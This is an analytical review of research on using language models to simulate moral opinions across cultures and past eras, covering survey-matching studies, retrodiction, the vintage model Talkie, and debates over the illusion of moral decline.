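Most of these results come from models that were already old by late 2026. Newer ones might fix the problems, but the evidence since then is mixed. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a review of 25 studies found that simulations were faithful for some outcomes and distorted groups in others. One commercial method did well at ranking new personal-care products by how likely people were to buy them, reaching about 90 percent of the reliability with which people repeat their own answers. But such purchases are seldom divisive, so this result may not carry over to moral questions.

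Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, first tested 85 small models that shared a design and a source of web text but differed in how much computation was used to train them. The models had three tasks: matching the distribution of answers in the World Values Survey, predicting choices in psychological experiments, and predicting the 2019 answers of Americans surveyed repeatedly since 1986. Errors fell steadily on all three as training computation increased. The researchers then tested 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see whether models that did better on general benchmarks were also better simulators.

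General ability explained 60 percent of the differences in how well models matched public opinion in Canada, but only 6 percent in Pakistan. The link between general ability and matching opinion tended to be closer for regions whose cities the training text mentioned more often. The best model predicted people's later answers correctly 65 percent of the time, and the researchers estimated that another five percentage points would take over a thousand times more computation.

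Some of Ziems and colleagues' forecasts look too optimistic. For Myanmar, the lowest average mismatch between simulated and real answers was 0.48, where 0 is perfect, and they estimated that 83 times more computation could bring it close to zero. That estimate assumes the mismatch falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computation. But the paper's general formula is a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining mismatch. With a slope of −0.25, 83 times more computation would reduce the mismatch to about 0.16, and no finite amount would eliminate it. Ziems and colleagues do advise treating such figures as rough magnitudes. They tested only base models on multiple-choice tasks, so their results don't cover the reasoning models of 2026.

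The link with training text is the most worrying finding for simulating past eras, because a company can buy more computation but can't add to the diaries that farm labourers wrote in 1845.

Researchers can also give the model more information about each respondent. The usual demographic details are surprisingly weak predictors of a person's answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. They gave each model a respondent's demographic details, the respondent's answers to 28 questions, and the overall distribution of answers, then had it predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. Despite the paper's title, both sets of questions came from the same survey.

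The best language model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer and 47.0 percent for a statistical model that used only demographic details. A conventional machine-learning model trained on other respondents to the same survey, and given the same 28 answers, was right 58.3 percent of the time. This suggests that a person's other opinions are far more informative than their age or education. Similarly, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that the set-ups that most often outperformed a benchmark based on human data used little or no demographic information.

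Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The language models averaged 67.2 percent on which party would best improve welfare but only 23.3 percent on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The conventional model reached 56.1 percent on the independence question. That question was harder because it had eleven possible answers, but Ku and colleagues also suspect that safety training made the language models hedge. If so, language models may simulate views more reliably on moral questions that were controversial in 1881 but no longer are than on those that are still controversial today.

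Interviews provide a much fuller description. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built 1,052 simulated people, each from a long interview with a real American. These agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a participant gave the same answer both times on 80 percent of questions, an agent that matched 68 percent would score 85 percent. *Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2026 version of this work as finding that agents built from interviews and survey answers outperform those given only demographic details.

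A few historical populations left comparable interviews. In the early 1970s, Paul Thompson and his colleagues interviewed more than 400 people about their family lives in Edwardian Britain. An agent built from one of these interviews would have much more information than one given only a description such as "a shopkeeper in Leeds". But the speakers were remembering events from sixty or seventy years earlier, and nobody can question them again two weeks later to check whether the agent predicts their answers.

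Real answers from an earlier date can be more useful than a simulation. Jiang and colleagues matched American and Chinese respondents in one wave of the World Values Survey with similar people from the previous wave, then combined the earlier person's answer with GPT-4o's. On six questions not used to tune the method, the combination was more accurate than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. But in China, the earlier answers alone were more accurate than the combination on all six. A researcher who simulates the past should therefore check whether the model is more accurate than assuming that people thought what similar people had thought a few years before.

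### Filling the gaps in an old survey

The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion since 1972, but most of its questions appear in only one or two years. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tried to fill the gaps by estimating what people would have answered in past years when a question was not asked, which they call retrodiction. Their data include 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions up to 2021, and they reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement.

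The method uses a language model, Alpaca-7B, to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers, not to answer as a persona. Two more lists, one for the respondent and one for the year, start out random, and training adjusts them until people with similar patterns of answers have similar numbers. A smaller network combines all three lists to estimate the probability that the respondent would have agreed in that year. Survey weights then turn the individual estimates into a national percentage.

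Kim and Lee tested the method by hiding answers they already had. In one test they hid all the answers to a question in certain years, and in another the entire question. The first row of the table gives the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who agreed above one who disagreed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Question hidden in some years | Question hidden entirely |
|---|---|---|
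| Correct ranking of individuals | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Correlation with real national percentages | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
| National percentages within 5 points | 73.6% | 17.5% |

The results for missing years are impressive, but much of that success may be because opinion usually changes gradually. Where a question had results from at least two other years, a simple trend line did about as well, with an average error of 3.0 points compared with 3.8 for the model overall. The model is most useful when training includes only one year of answers to a question, because a trend line needs at least two. Its average error in those cases was 5.1 points.

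Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with polls by other organisations, held in the Roper Center's archive. In 624 cases where the General Social Survey had not asked the question that year, the estimates differed from the polls by 12.0 points on average. The survey's own results differed from such polls by 11.2 points when both asked the same question, so the model was nearly as close to the polls as the real survey was. Because the survey and the polls differ so much, the comparison cannot rule out errors of several points in the model's estimates.

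Same-sex marriage is the example closest to research on moral change. The survey asked about it in seven waves between 2006 and 2018, and the model extended the trend back to 1972. Its estimates closely follow outside polls, but those polls begin in 1992, so the comparison can't test the estimates for the previous twenty years. Someone looking at a graph of the whole trend could easily assume that these earlier estimates are as well supported as the later ones.

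Retrodiction works because the people surveyed in the missing year answered other questions. An American surveyed in 1975, for example, gave no opinion on same-sex marriage but did answer questions on many related subjects. The model relies mostly on a person's other beliefs. When Kim and Lee shuffled the lists of numbers that represented respondents, the ranking score fell from 0.857 to 0.720, whereas shuffling the years lowered it only to 0.849.

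There are no such respondents for 1881. Simulating that year would be harder than even the test in which Kim and Lee hid a question entirely, because the model still had each person's answers to other questions. The figure most relevant to a historian would therefore probably be lower than the 17.5 percent for questions never asked, and far below the 73.6 percent for missing years.

### A model that had not heard of COVID-19

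GPT-3's training text happened to end in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used this cutoff to test whether a model can anticipate how people would divide over an issue its training text never mentioned. This is closer to simulating the past than retrodiction is, because the model learned only from text, with no survey respondents to match.

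The researchers began each prompt by describing the speaker as either a strong conservative and lifelong Republican or a strong liberal and lifelong Democrat. They then briefly explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic, introduced one of 49 issues, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "I believe this is a". They tried several wordings of each issue and collected 500 completions for every prompt, 179,000 in all. A program scored each completion by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".

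The simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones in 84 percent of cases. That direction was not obvious in advance, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Someone relying on that research in 2019 might have expected conservatives to demand masks. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answers, simulated conservatives often appealed to freedom and distrust of government, and simulated liberals to safety and trust in science.

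The model also made mistakes. The conservatives it simulated were more willing to require proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and more afraid of the virus, which some of them described as a Chinese weapon. Some of the simulated liberals were unafraid because they trusted the government and scientists to cope. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such failures may mark points where history departed from what earlier discourse would have led people to expect, but they accept that these may just be errors. The two explanations are hard to separate even for 2020, when surveys recorded what people thought. For 1881, a researcher would have no survey to show that the model had failed.

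The 84 percent figure also counts only the direction of the difference between two groups, so a model could score perfectly while being far off on how many people in either group supported masks. Guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers checked their prompts on 37 older political questions. For 35 of them, most wordings gave the right direction, but GPT-3's training data included plenty of text about those subjects.

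The wording of the questions may also have hinted at how each side would answer. The researchers wrote them after the pandemic had divided the country, when phrases such as "mask mandate" and "letting individuals choose" were already associated with one side or the other. In October 2019 nobody had yet framed masks as a matter of personal liberty. Replacing "mandate" with "requirement" weakened some of the differences over vaccines, which suggests that wording accounted for part of the result. A cutoff keeps later ideas out of a model's training text but not out of the prompt, so a question can still introduce them.

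### What carries over to an era without surveys

A researcher might simulate English opinion about the theatre in 1881 and cite these studies as evidence that the method works. That argument holds only if several things that are true of the modern United States were equally true of England in 1881.

One assumption is that people's opinions are related, so knowing some of them helps to predict others. This probably holds for past eras too. Victorian churches, parties and temperance societies all taught their members to connect one moral question with another, so a person who had pledged not to drink was presumably more likely to disapprove of theatres.

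It is less certain that a researcher can identify the right groups. Kozlowski and colleagues could use "liberal" and "conservative" because Americans describe themselves with these labels and the labels predict opinions on many subjects. In 1881 the difference between church and chapel may have mattered more than party on some moral questions and much less on others. A researcher can study this in period sources but has to do so before writing the prompts, because using present-day political categories would build presentism into the design.

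The link between text and population does not hold for past eras. GPT-3 was trained on the online arguments of millions of ordinary Americans and on decades of polls, while the surviving text of 1881 comes from a much narrower group. Kim and Lee found that even with real survey answers, their estimates were somewhat less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income. With no answers from such people, the errors could be far larger, and researchers could not measure them.

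The argument also depends on the new question being similar to those in the tests. If a model's estimates are usually within 12 points on hundreds of questions, researchers can reasonably apply about the same error range to another question of the same kind. This works even if the bias varies randomly between topics, because the tests show how large it tends to be. But the tested questions come from modern American surveys, and a question about theatres in 1881 isn't a random draw from that set. The error range would have to come from tests on Victorian questions.

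Despite these objections, a vintage model could still suggest which of two well-documented groups was likely to object more strongly to something new, and what reasons each would give. On Poibeau's validity ladder, this is a claim about discourse, and a historian could test it against sermons and newspapers. The studies do not justify population estimates, such as reporting that 60 percent of English people disapproved of the theatre.

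Stronger claims would need evidence about populations from before polling. Referendums provide some. In 1915 the men of Massachusetts rejected votes for women by nearly two to one. New York's voters also rejected it that year, then approved it in 1917. A researcher could have a model trained on text up to 1913 predict these results, along with votes on alcohol and other moral questions, and publish the predictions before comparing them with the returns. That text would already cover several earlier suffrage referendums, so the model would have to do better than a forecast based on those alone. Even perfect predictions would validate the model only for men who were entitled to vote and chose to do so, and would not show whether it could simulate the views of the women of Massachusetts.

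## Moral views of other present-day cultures

Simulating a present-day Egyptian or German is much like simulating a Victorian, because in each case the model has to express views other than its default ones. But researchers can check simulations of living people against more than survey answers. An Egyptian who reads a simulated answer can object that nobody she knows would reason that way, a check that isn't possible for simulations of people from 1850. A single objection proves little, though, since people sometimes dislike an accurate portrait of their own society.

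### From a survey question to a distance

Most of these tests rely on two sources, the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses the moral questions from both. In the World Values Survey data, people in 55 countries rated 19 kinds of conduct from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the Pew data, people in 39 countries called eight kinds of conduct morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. The topics in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) include divorce, homosexuality, abortion, sex before marriage, tax cheating and bribery. Researchers put such questions to a model, name a country, and compare the model's answers with those of people who live there.

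Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built an early version of this test called GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,556 questions from the two surveys. They asked one of Anthropic's chat models the questions in three ways: as written, with the added words "How would someone from [country] answer", and translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They then compared the probability that the model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. When the questions were asked as written, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country such as China or Russia made the answers most similar to opinion there, but translation alone did not.

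That success on average concealed some serious errors on single questions. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable:

| Percentage of answers | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russians | 42.1 | about 31 | about 26.9 |
| Model answering as a Russian | 0.5 | 73.9 | 25.6 |

A simple way to measure the gap is the total variation distance. If $P$ is the distribution of real answers and $Q$ the simulated one,

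$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

The three differences here are 41.6, 42.9 and 1.3 percentage points. Half their sum is 42.9 points, a distance of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 43 of every 100 simulated Russians would have to change their answer for the group to match real Russians. The true figure could be higher because the last column combines "not a moral issue" with "depends on the situation".

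When the model gave a reason, it cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity. When the prompt named no country, it answered "unacceptable" only 0.8 percent of the time and "depends on the situation" 67.3 percent of the time. Naming Russia therefore replaced an evasive answer with a stereotype, and the simulated answers left out the large group of Russians who see nothing wrong with unmarried sex. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too little text about particular countries to learn more than superficial associations.

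Total variation treats all wrong answers alike, which makes little sense on a ten-point scale. For ordered answers, researchers usually measure how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, as in the earlier theatre example.

### What naming a country does for newer models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, provide some of the best evidence for persona prompting. They had models estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions. Their score is 1 minus the average distance as a share of the scale's length, so a perfect match scores 1.

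| Country and model | No country, English | No country, local language | Persona, English | Persona, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| China, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| Germany, GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Germany, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.045 from the Chinese persona is small in absolute terms but large relative to the range of its scores. Without a persona, the model scored 0.897 for the United States, among its best matches, and 0.786 for Egypt, among its worst.

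In Liu and colleagues' tests, once GPT-5 had been given a persona, switching to Chinese added only 0.003, and switching to German added almost nothing. These GPT-5 figures don't support their conclusion that matching the prompt's language to the country steers models better than existing methods do. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten somewhat older models in eleven languages, also found that naming a culture helped more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

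Translation can also change the moral question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the survey item on "having casual sex" in English becomes intercourse with frequently changing partners in German and sex outside marriage in Arabic. A German and an Egyptian who give different answers may therefore be judging different acts.

The wording of the request also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared "Answer as if you are from Egypt" with "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" across 101 questions and 13 countries. The persona reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from real opinion from 0.344 to 0.313, while the request for a forecast reduced it from 0.343 to 0.270. Forecasts also did better than personas for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A historian studying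 Leeds shopkeepers might therefore get more accurate answers by asking the model how a shopkeeper would answer than by asking it to play one.

These distances can't reach zero when people in a country disagree, because each model gave only one answer per question. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.40 away from the real distribution. The measure therefore favors models that give the prevailing view and can't test whether they can also represent the minority view.

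The benefit also depended heavily on the country. Forecasting brought GPT-5.4 closer to real opinion by an average of 0.114 in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, 0.093 in India and 0.081 in Russia. The gain was only 0.025 in the United States, 0.018 in Canada and 0.010 in Britain, and Qwen3 got worse in these three. Models seem to capture the big, much-discussed contrasts between countries and miss the finer ones. The gain also varied by subject. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science but only 0.076 on morality and worldview. On trust in institutions, it overestimated Indians' trust and missed the high trust that people in China report.

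Some models refuse to answer the most contested questions. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) left out GPT-3.5's results for Libya because the model refused all ten wordings of a question about how justifiable homosexuality is from a Libyan point of view. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79 percent of Wedgwood and colleagues' requests for forecasts, largely because of refusals in Arabic. Even a good average score may therefore exclude the questions on which a society differs most from the model's makers.

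Models also sometimes err towards intolerance on this subject. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked Google's older PaLM model about having homosexual neighbours, and too many of its uncorrected answers were objections. Even after a statistical correction, the answers were closest to public opinion in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from public opinion in the Netherlands.

### Differences at half their size

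A model can do well on many of these measures by reproducing judgments that nearly every society shares. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) separated accuracy about these shared judgments from accuracy about particular societies. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how appropriate people in 90 societies would find 150 situations, such as arguing at a party. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people.

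Within a society, the models were good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at telling which societies were stricter about a given situation, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. Most of the survey respondents were students and none of the samples was nationally representative, though asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

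People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation could not explain the difference between their answers. None of the four models reproduced that difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also prompted the models without naming a society. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their own portrayal of the United States, and for the fourth that portrayal ranked second. Real American opinion ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to the models' answers. A model's default answers resemble its portrayal of Americans, so a researcher can't remove the default's influence by subtracting Americans' actual survey answers.

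### Knowing the marks of a group

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, offer an explanation for why a model might know little about a culture beyond its most famous features. They borrow a distinction from linguistics. When someone from the American Midwest calls a fizzy drink "pop", the word is evidence of where the speaker comes from. People elsewhere also know that Midwesterners say "pop", and use that knowledge to joke about them or imitate them. Text about a group mostly contains this second kind of information. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems which collect facts about cultures from such text can learn only stereotypes, and learn more about the writers than about the people they describe.

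Stereotypes can also persist after their causes are gone. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that comes from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

The argument applies most strongly to datasets of cultural facts. A general language model also learns from what Pittsburghers write to each other about other things, so it could pick up habits that nobody has remarked on. But when a prompt names a group, the model may draw mainly on text that also names the group, as Wang and colleagues suspected happens with identity labels. Eriksson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Travellers and guidebooks comment on where couples may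 kiss, but few people write about where one may read a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but call it provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours.

For Zhou and colleagues, culture is something people do together, including when they argue over who belongs, and no list of facts can capture it. In moral questions, this means that knowing a group's values is different from being able to apply them as a member would. Suppose that an employer in Shenzhen offers a man from Chengdu a much better job, but his widowed father can no longer live alone. May the son put him in a care home? Two simulated neighbours might give these invented replies:

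- "In China we honour our parents. Confucius taught filial piety, and a good son would never send his father away."
- "If the father agrees and it's a decent place, yes. But he sold his own flat to buy his son's, so the family will say the boy took the money and left."

The first neighbour describes Chinese values to a foreigner, while the second takes a son's duty to his parents for granted and works out what this son should do. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and a model could match the Chinese percentages exactly while giving only replies like the first neighbour's.

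The second reply doesn't prove understanding, because a fluent model can invent convincing details. A better test would change the facts of the case. The father might ask to go into the home himself, a sister might live next door, or the father might have deserted the family when the son was six. Researchers could give each version to the model and to people in Chengdu, and see whether the same changes alter both sets of verdicts. They could also add an irrelevant detail, such as a portrait of Confucius on the father's wall. If the portrait changes the model's verdict and the desertion doesn't, the model has picked up the culture's outward signs but can't reason with its values. People in Chengdu would surely disagree about some versions, and a good simulation should be able to argue both sides.

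### From foreign countries to past eras

Scarce training data is a problem for simulating both present-day cultures and past eras, as the scaling results of Ziems and colleagues suggested, but some past groups may be easier to simulate than some living ones. A model has probably read more by English clergymen of 1850 than by living Burmese monks, so a poor score for Myanmar doesn't show that it will fail with the clergymen.

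Outsiders' descriptions are probably a bigger problem when simulating the past than when simulating present-day cultures. Russians can respond to what foreigners write about them, and models learn from those responses, but Victorians can't respond to modern novels about them. The simulated Russians almost never accepted unmarried sex, although four in ten living Russians do. A model that misses such a common view could also easily miss one held by a tenth of Victorians, and there is no survey of Victorians to reveal the error.

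The compression of differences matters most in studying moral change. Eriksson and colleagues also had the models estimate how people in 26 societies would have rated 120 situations twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the changes measured between a 2000–2003 survey and the recent one. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction 56 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65 percent of the time, and the others between 46 and 52 percent. Part of Gemini's success came from situations that involved listening to music on headphones, where the change was obvious. With those situations removed, its estimates rose by only about 0.08 points for every point of measured change. The two surveys questioned different people, so some of the measured change may not be real, but three of these models did not reliably estimate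 even the direction of change over twenty years. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave of the World Values Survey better than the two before it.

Tests on other present-day cultures don't prepare researchers for how a language changes over time. A bilingual reader can point out that the Arabic question about casual sex has a different meaning, but an English reader may not notice that "intercourse" in a letter of 1830 usually meant conversation or dealings between people, and no one from 1830 can correct the mistake. Prompting a model in English also does little to indicate the period, much as prompting in Arabic failed to distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia.

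Tests on living cultures can't detect hindsight about outcomes either. When a model simulates a Turk's view of free speech today, its training data can't include how Turkey's arguments about free speech will end. But the data does show that slavery in America was abolished in 1865 and condemned by later generations, and this could affect how the model simulates an American of 1850. A method could therefore pass every test on living cultures and still give the American moral doubts that come from hindsight.

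## Simulated moral views checked against polls and texts

Testing whether a simulated American of 1850 or 1930 has the views of a real one requires comparing the simulation with evidence from that time. Very few researchers have done this for moral questions. The closest to a direct check is in *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), in which Yakura and colleagues had people talk to Talkie, the vintage model whose training text ends in 1930. They mainly wanted to know whether the conversation would change how people see the past, but they took their moral questions from old opinion surveys, so they could also compare Talkie's answers with the public's.

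### From a poll question to an unfinished sentence

The questions came from early Gallup polls and the General Social Survey. Yakura and colleagues dropped any that depended on later events, along with questions about facts, predictions or people's own behaviour. For example, they rejected one on whether smoking causes lung cancer because a change in the answers would reflect new medical knowledge rather than a change in morals. They used 12 of the remaining 41 questions, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

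In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry when her husband could support her. About four in five said no. When the General Social Survey asked almost the same question in 1972, about two-thirds said yes. Yakura and colleagues turned the question into an unfinished sentence about "a married woman taking a paying job" although her husband can support the household. The model has to supply a verdict, then a reason after the word "because". The unfinished sentence contains no moral vocabulary, so any judgment has to come from the model.

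Small changes in wording had large effects. An early version of the abortion question was about a woman who ends a pregnancy. Talkie answered as if it were about childbirth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately". If they hadn't read the replies, they might have recorded a kind remark about mothers as approval of abortion.

The other questions covered contraception, capital punishment, spanking, euthanasia, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, gun permits and the employment of a gay teacher. The set is not a fair sample of moral questions. The researchers favoured General Social Survey questions on which opinion had changed most, and Talkie and the modern comparison model ended up on opposite sides of ten of the twelve. None of the questions was about theft, lying or cruelty, on which people in 1930 and today would presumably agree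 much more.

### How the researchers chose Talkie's answers

Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question. They also ran each question once with the model always picking the most likely word. In each run, Talkie first gave a one-word judgment, which the researchers then inserted into a second prompt that asked for a reason of at most twelve words. When they had asked for both at once, Talkie had tended to repeat its judgment as the reason.

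The researchers then read the replies and picked one per question as the reference answer. It had to be coherent and substantive, and avoid circular reasoning. Among replies that met these criteria, they prioritized the verdict Talkie gave most often, and preferred reasons that participants today could understand and might guess. They did not edit the wording. The reference answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

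That answer is hard to classify because "unsuccessful" predicts how the marriage will turn out. Someone who said it in 1930 probably disapproved, but that is an inference. Choosing a single reply also hides how divided the 25 replies were. On spanking and euthanasia, Talkie's verdicts fell on both sides, yet participants saw only one reference answer for each. The preference for guessable reasons is also a concern, because it favours replies that match what people today already expect someone in 1930 to think.

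The paper is also inconsistent about which version of Talkie produced the answers. One appendix describes a model without instruction tuning, while another describes the version used with participants as instruction-tuned. This matters because Claude models helped train Talkie's chat version and could have softened its moral views.

In 94 of 300 trial runs, the modern model, GPT-5.5, commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose one of two. Some of the contrast between 1930 and the present therefore comes from forcing GPT-5.5 to answer more definitely than it normally would.

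### Five out of eight

After choosing the reference answers, Yakura and colleagues compared them with the oldest available poll results. Talkie's verdict matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions, or five of seven without abortion. A coin would often do as well. If each answer had an even chance of matching, the probability of at least five matches in eight would be

$$P(X \ge 5) = \frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36$$

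The probability of getting at least five of seven right by coin flip is 29/128, or about 0.23. The result is therefore very weak evidence that Talkie can reproduce what the public thought. It is also weak evidence that Talkie can't, because a model that was right 80 percent of the time would get five or fewer out of eight in about one test in five.

The paper doesn't list which answers disagreed, but abortion must be one, since leaving it out removes a disagreement and keeps all five matches. The abortion comparison was poor because Talkie's answer was about abortion in general, while the 1962 poll question was about a particular case. That case was presumably Sherri Finkbine's. She was an Arizona television presenter who had an abortion in Sweden after taking thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects. About half of Americans said she had done the right thing.

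The two unidentified disagreements could be more revealing. Gallup polls in the late 1930s found majority support for making information about birth control available, so if Talkie condemned contraception, it may have been reproducing a caricature of the period. If it approved of married women working, that would suggest a modern influence. A table comparing the split among Talkie's 25 verdicts with each poll's percentages would let readers judge. It would also show whether Talkie was as divided as the public, which a comparison of majorities can't show.

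All these polls came after Talkie's cutoff, since Gallup began polling in 1935. The question about sex before marriage dates from 1969, almost forty years after the newest text Talkie learned from. Even the 1936 poll, taken only six years after the cutoff, may show more disapproval than a 1930 poll would have, because many Americans during the Depression resented married women for holding jobs that unemployed men might have had. Gallup's early samples also aimed to represent voters and included too few women, Black Americans and poor people. Yakura and colleagues accept that agreement with these polls is evidence about the model's voice but does not test that voice against opinion from its own era.

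A few earlier surveys exist. In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd had high-school students in Muncie, Indiana, mark a list of statements about religion, patriotism and other subjects as true or false. Students in one town don't represent the whole country, but they answered before Talkie's cutoff, and a researcher could ask Talkie to answer as one of them. The Lynds published the results in a book in 1929, so the researcher would first have to check that the book is not in Talkie's training text.

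### The illusion of moral decline

Yakura and colleagues designed the conversations to change the belief that morality is declining, which Mastroianni and Gilbert had studied in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 questions from American surveys between 1949 and 2019 that asked whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse. They then examined 107 questions about current behavior, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before. If people had been getting worse, these answers should have worsened too, but they barely changed between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion.

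They suggest that the present looks bad because people notice bad news about strangers more than good news, and that the past looks good because bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, the illusion should weaken for times people can't remember. In one study, Americans rated people in 2021 as less kind, honest, nice and good than people in the year the respondent was born, but they saw no decline over the forty years before that.

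There is strong evidence that people believe in a moral decline, but weaker evidence that they are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most questions about present behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few long series, the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 percent over roughly fifty years. Under Mastroianni and Gilbert's method, this drop was negligible because the survey year explained only about 0.8 percent of the variation in answers.

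That percentage makes the change sound much smaller than it was. Each person gives one of two answers, so nearly all the variation is between people surveyed in the same year. If the share falls steadily from 45 to 30 percent, the fraction that the year explains is

$$R^2 \approx \frac{0.15^2/12}{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.008$$

The numerator is the variance between years, and the denominator is the variance of all the answers, assuming an average share of 37.5 percent. A drop of fifteen percentage points can therefore produce exactly the small figure in question.

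Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) disputes another of their findings, that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate since 1949. The 177 cases include over 70 different questions, and combining them can hide a trend in the answers to a single question. For example, answers to a question about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics became clearly more negative over time.

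Astral Codex Ten also proposes that people judge the present by the standards they grew up with. Someone raised in 1940 to value chastity and churchgoing would have seen a real decline by those standards. Mastroianni and Gilbert's questions about present behaviour left out sex and religion, but Talkie was asked about such standards. If it condemns sex before marriage, a participant today and a person from 1930 might each think less of the other.

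### What talking to Talkie changed

Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned each to Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, then tried to guess how it had completed four of the twelve sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and received a score after every attempt. Before and after these tasks, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

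The score is the rating for today minus the rating for 100 years ago, so it is negative when someone believes in moral decline. The changes were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.08 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.79 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Participants in the Talkie group came to think worse of people 100 years ago, whose average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed.

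The Talkie group still believed in some moral decline. Judging by the averages, they rated people of 20 years ago about half a point above people today, down from roughly 0.9 points before the conversation. Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that the illusion arises in this recent period because most participants can remember it. Talking to Talkie seems to have changed people's view of the 1920s much more than it corrected their memories of the 2000s.

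None of this shows that the new picture was accurate. Someone who reads that interracial marriages are unsuccessful may lower their opinion of people in 1930 whether or not most people then would have agreed, and a harsher caricature might have lowered it further. The final score of 0.07 is close to zero, which would be correct if people in 1930 valued kindness and honesty as much as people do now. That can't be checked either, because Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys of present behaviour go back only to 1965.

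The subjects of the conversations may also have caused the change in ratings, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated kindness and honesty after reading about women's work, race, sex and punishment, and many chose to ask Talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality. How well participants predicted the model's answers had almost no relation to how much their beliefs changed, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on learning to reason as the model did.

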